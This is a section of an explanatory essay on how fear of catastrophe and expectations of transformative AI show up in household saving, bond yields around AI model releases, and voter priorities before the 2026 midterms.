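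Technical fixes for AI risk also differ from those for climate change, because they may themselves rely on AI. People who hear that AI systems will soon supervise other AI systems might worry less, as people did after reading about carbon removal, or they might see the supervising systems as another danger.

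## Saving, voting and markets

Saving, investing and voting have real consequences, unlike answering a survey. People who fear a catastrophe seem to save less, which fits the idea that they give later years less weight. Most of this evidence comes from the Cold War. The evidence on AI includes bond prices, which reflect investors' beliefs, and the low priority that American voters gave AI six months before the 2026 midterm elections.

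### Fear of nuclear war and household saving

Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added the threat of nuclear war to a standard statistical model of American saving. One measure of the threat was the "doomsday clock", which the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set closer to midnight when they think the danger has grown. Another was the amount of press coverage of nuclear war. On every measure, Americans saved significantly less when the threat was greater, and the effect was large.

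Slemrod did not consider these tests conclusive. The editors move the clock only every few years, so several decades of data contain few changes, and inflation, taxes and share prices were changing too. The clock also reflects the views of experts, which the public may not have shared. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, addressed this second problem by compiling decades of polls on whether the public expected nuclear war. They still found that, for much of the period from 1948 to 1993, people saved less when they expected war.

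Comparing individuals avoids the problem of other changes over time. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, after fear of war had fallen a long way. The share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher dropped from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% by 1989. People who thought nuclear war was more likely were less likely to be saving at all. They also planned to save less relative to what they were already saving, which is hard to explain by poverty alone.

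These links remained after adjustment for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. But a generally pessimistic person may both fear war and doubt that her savings will keep their value, and the adjustment may not have fully removed the effect of such pessimism. The sample was also small. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives its size as 431 people. In a sample of that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant (1.96 ÷ √431). If the true correlation was weaker than that, any statistically significant estimate would have overstated its size.

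The studies suggest that the wish to have savings after a war was weaker than the feeling that there might be no future to save for. They provide less evidence about willingness to pay for prevention, because none of them measured support for arms control or any other policy.

### People who learn how long they are likely to live

Studies of people whose own life expectancy changed provide better evidence that people save less when they expect a shorter future. Chow and colleagues review several of these studies. A new AIDS treatment reached different parts of Malawi at different times, and people whose life expectancy rose as a result saved more and spent more on education. In a separate experiment in Malawi, researchers gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about their chances of survival. Those who learned that they would probably live longer than they had thought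 invested more in farming and livestock.

Expectations affect education in a similar way. Huntington's disease is an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60. People who found out early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who found out later.

The experiment in Malawi changed people's behaviour by giving them information about life expectancy, as Menon and Zhang tried to do with AI timelines. People may accept health information more readily than a forecast about technology, especially if they can check it against what happens to their neighbours. Saving should also fall more among people who expect AI to kill everybody than among farmers who expect to die young, because the farmers can still leave their livestock to their children.

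Researchers have yet to show whether people who expect advanced AI soon save less or choose different courses and careers. Theory gives no clear prediction, because someone who expects AI to make her rich or kill her has less reason to save, while someone who expects it to take her job has more. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes another reason to save. In its economic model, households that expect transformative AI try to build up wealth before it arrives, and they accept lower returns on their capital because wealth will have a strategic value. Even if a study found no average link between AI timelines and saving, some people might be saving more and others less.

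### Why a boom and a catastrophe should both raise interest rates

Real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation, rise when fewer people want to lend or more people want to borrow, so they should rise if enough people save less because of AI. Chow and colleagues argue that both good and bad forms of transformative AI should have this effect. They define the good form as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and the bad form as AI that causes human extinction. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die before they can use their savings.

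Under the Ramsey rule, with time preference of 1% and θ of 1, a rise in expected growth from 1% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 2% to 31%. Data from up to 89 countries suggest a weaker relationship. When expected growth rose by 1 percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average, and changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. At that average, a rise in expected growth to 30% would still add about 15 points to interest rates.

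In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors don't consider transformative AI nearly certain, but weaker evidence that they dismiss it. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI will make money worthless within 30 years, either by killing everyone or by making everything free. A bond that pays out in 30 years should then lose 20% of its value. Its yield, the yearly return to someone who buys it now, would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points (−ln(0.8) ÷ 30), which ordinary movements in rates could easily hide. If investors saw the same 20% chance within 10 years, the yield on a 10-year bond would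 rise by 2.2 percentage points, which would be much harder to miss.

### Bond yields around the release of new AI models

Researchers can avoid the problem of other influences on interest rates by looking at how yields move when AI news arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US government bonds around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

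Bond yields fell around these model releases, although the simple theory predicts that they should rise on news suggesting that transformative AI is closer. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. Yields tended to start falling before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models, and the fall lasted about six weeks afterwards.

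To check whether the change in yields could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times using random dates within each year. After adjusting for the number of different bonds they tested, they found that a change as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time in the three weeks either side of a release, and about 13% of the time in the six weeks either side. The evidence that yields react to AI releases is therefore fairly good for the shorter period and weak for the longer one.

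The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier. Around the other 13, the falls were smaller and not statistically significant. This pattern makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI progress, but does not show what they concluded from it.

In a simple model, the average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. These figures look too large. If the effects of the 30 releases add up, investors would have cut their yearly growth forecast by about 1.5 points in three years, while AI was improving quickly. It seems more likely that the model is wrong about why yields fell, or that the average fall partly reflects other events.

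Economists have proposed several reasons why yields could fall even though investors expect AI to raise growth. One is inequality, because if the gains from AI go mostly to shareholders, everyone else may expect to be poorer and want to hold more safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a newer model by Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero.

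Public finances offer another explanation. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that faster growth brings in much more tax but adds little to government spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, because investors would be more confident of repayment. Yields would fall as a result. This explanation depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, but Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

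### Open models and the longer trend in interest rates

The results also depend on which AI models researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify, to a sample of almost entirely closed ones. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by roughly the same amount around the median open one. Over all 47 releases, the net change was about zero.

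Open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved by similar amounts around releases of both. If yields mainly reflected beliefs about AI timelines, they should have moved in the same direction after both kinds of release. Investors may instead care about who will profit from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away, which weakens one of the main reasons for linking the falls in yields to AI progress.

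There is little sign that AI news has pushed up American interest rates, though some economists have credited AI with their rise since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested this with four estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail after temporary disturbances have passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about 1 percentage point, but over the three-day periods around AI releases, the four in the study fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Investors could still have raised their growth forecasts gradually between releases, which a study of three-day periods would miss.

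### Investors and the public

Bond prices reflect investors' beliefs, weighted by how much money they trade. A pension fund with $50 billion in bonds can move the price, while a nurse with $2,000 in a savings account can't, even if she is sure that AI will transform the world by 2030. In an election, her vote counts as much as the fund manager's. Chow and colleagues note that interest rates would reflect a coming boom or extinction even if ordinary consumers were completely short-sighted, provided that investors in financial markets could foresee it.

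The public's forecasts would hardly move interest rates. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the public expected annual economic growth to be only 0.4 percentage points higher in 2050 than in 2030. If real interest rates rise by half a point for each point of growth, that would add about 0.2 points. Low interest rates therefore don't contradict surveys in which many Americans expect expert-level AI within a few years, because most of the public seems to expect ordinary economic growth.

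Bond prices also provide no evidence of willingness to pay for safety. An investor who sells bonds because she fears extinction is trying to make the best use of her money before it happens, and the sale does nothing to prevent extinction.

### Rewards for disaster relief and preparedness

Voters have more influence on prevention than investors do, but they may not reward politicians for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. The president's party won more votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but not where it had spent more on preparing for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

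Impatience alone probably doesn't explain this. If the whole $15 arrived 10 years later, preparedness would still be worth its cost to anyone who discounts the future at less than about 31% a year (15^(1/10) ≈ 1.31). Some experiments on decisions about personal money produce rates that high, but people tend to be more patient about public policy. A simpler explanation is that relief is easier to see than prevention. Families know when the government sends them a cheque after a flood, but they may never learn that a new drain kept their house dry.

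Christensen and Rapeli, who ran the Finnish experiment on delayed benefits, object that county-level election results cannot show why people voted as they did. Voters may not have known that the government was choosing between preparedness and relief, and other issues may have mattered more to them. The county-level study is good evidence about the incentives politicians face, but much weaker evidence that voters don't care about the future.

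The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on a 2022 article by Anderson and colleagues, argues that legislators underestimate support for preparedness. Voters may well value preparedness without rewarding it if they rarely notice when the government prepares.

AI safety rules are likely to have the same problem. Customers would notice a delayed product but not a prevented accident. In polls, majorities say they want stricter AI rules, but a politician who passes them may gain few votes. Shorter timelines would help only if voters also became better at recognising when prevention has worked.

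### AI as an issue before the 2026 midterms

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay published six months before the November 2026 midterms, reports that AI was not among the 20 issues that mattered most to American voters. In a Fox News poll that let people name the most important issue in their own words, no more than 1% could have named AI. State legislators were concentrating on present problems, such as child safety and employers' use of AI to monitor workers.

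Data centres were the main exception. Senator Bernie Sanders had become outspoken about AI, and calls to halt data centre construction were growing. Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, said he would support "anything" that slowed it down.

Opposition to data centres does not show that voters were worried about a later catastrophe. People can object to a higher electricity bill or a chatbot that harms their child without having a view on when human-level AI will arrive. Someone who votes against a data centre to keep her bill down is also trying to avoid a cost now, whereas a long-term policy would require her to accept one. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that some of the opposition may just be to large buildings nearby.

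The parties also disagreed about what to do. According to the essay, voters in both parties supported AI regulation in general, but Democrats wanted much more intervention than Republicans when pollsters asked about specific economic issues. In state legislatures, Democratic bills mostly dealt with surveillance and automated decisions about hiring and firing, while Republican bills concentrated on collecting data and planning for workforce changes. The essay predicts that voters will become more divided if politicians start to debate specific policies in public, so the broad support in polls may not last through an election campaign.

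Anger about present harms could help politicians pass rules against distant risks. A law that puts government testers inside AI companies could reduce the risk of a catastrophe even if most of its supporters were worried about losing their jobs.

Actual job losses would probably affect votes more than forecasts of them do. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a serious backlash if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points, a threshold it calls arbitrary, and people blame AI. By its account, the president's party has tended to lose about 1 point of the vote when unemployment rises by 1 point. The effect extends well beyond people who lose work, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbours and to people like themselves.

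Such a backlash would show that voters respond to visible harm, but not that they would pay to prevent harm they only expect. A ballot measure that raised taxes to fund AI safety testing would test that better, particularly if pollsters also asked voters when they expected AI to become dangerous.
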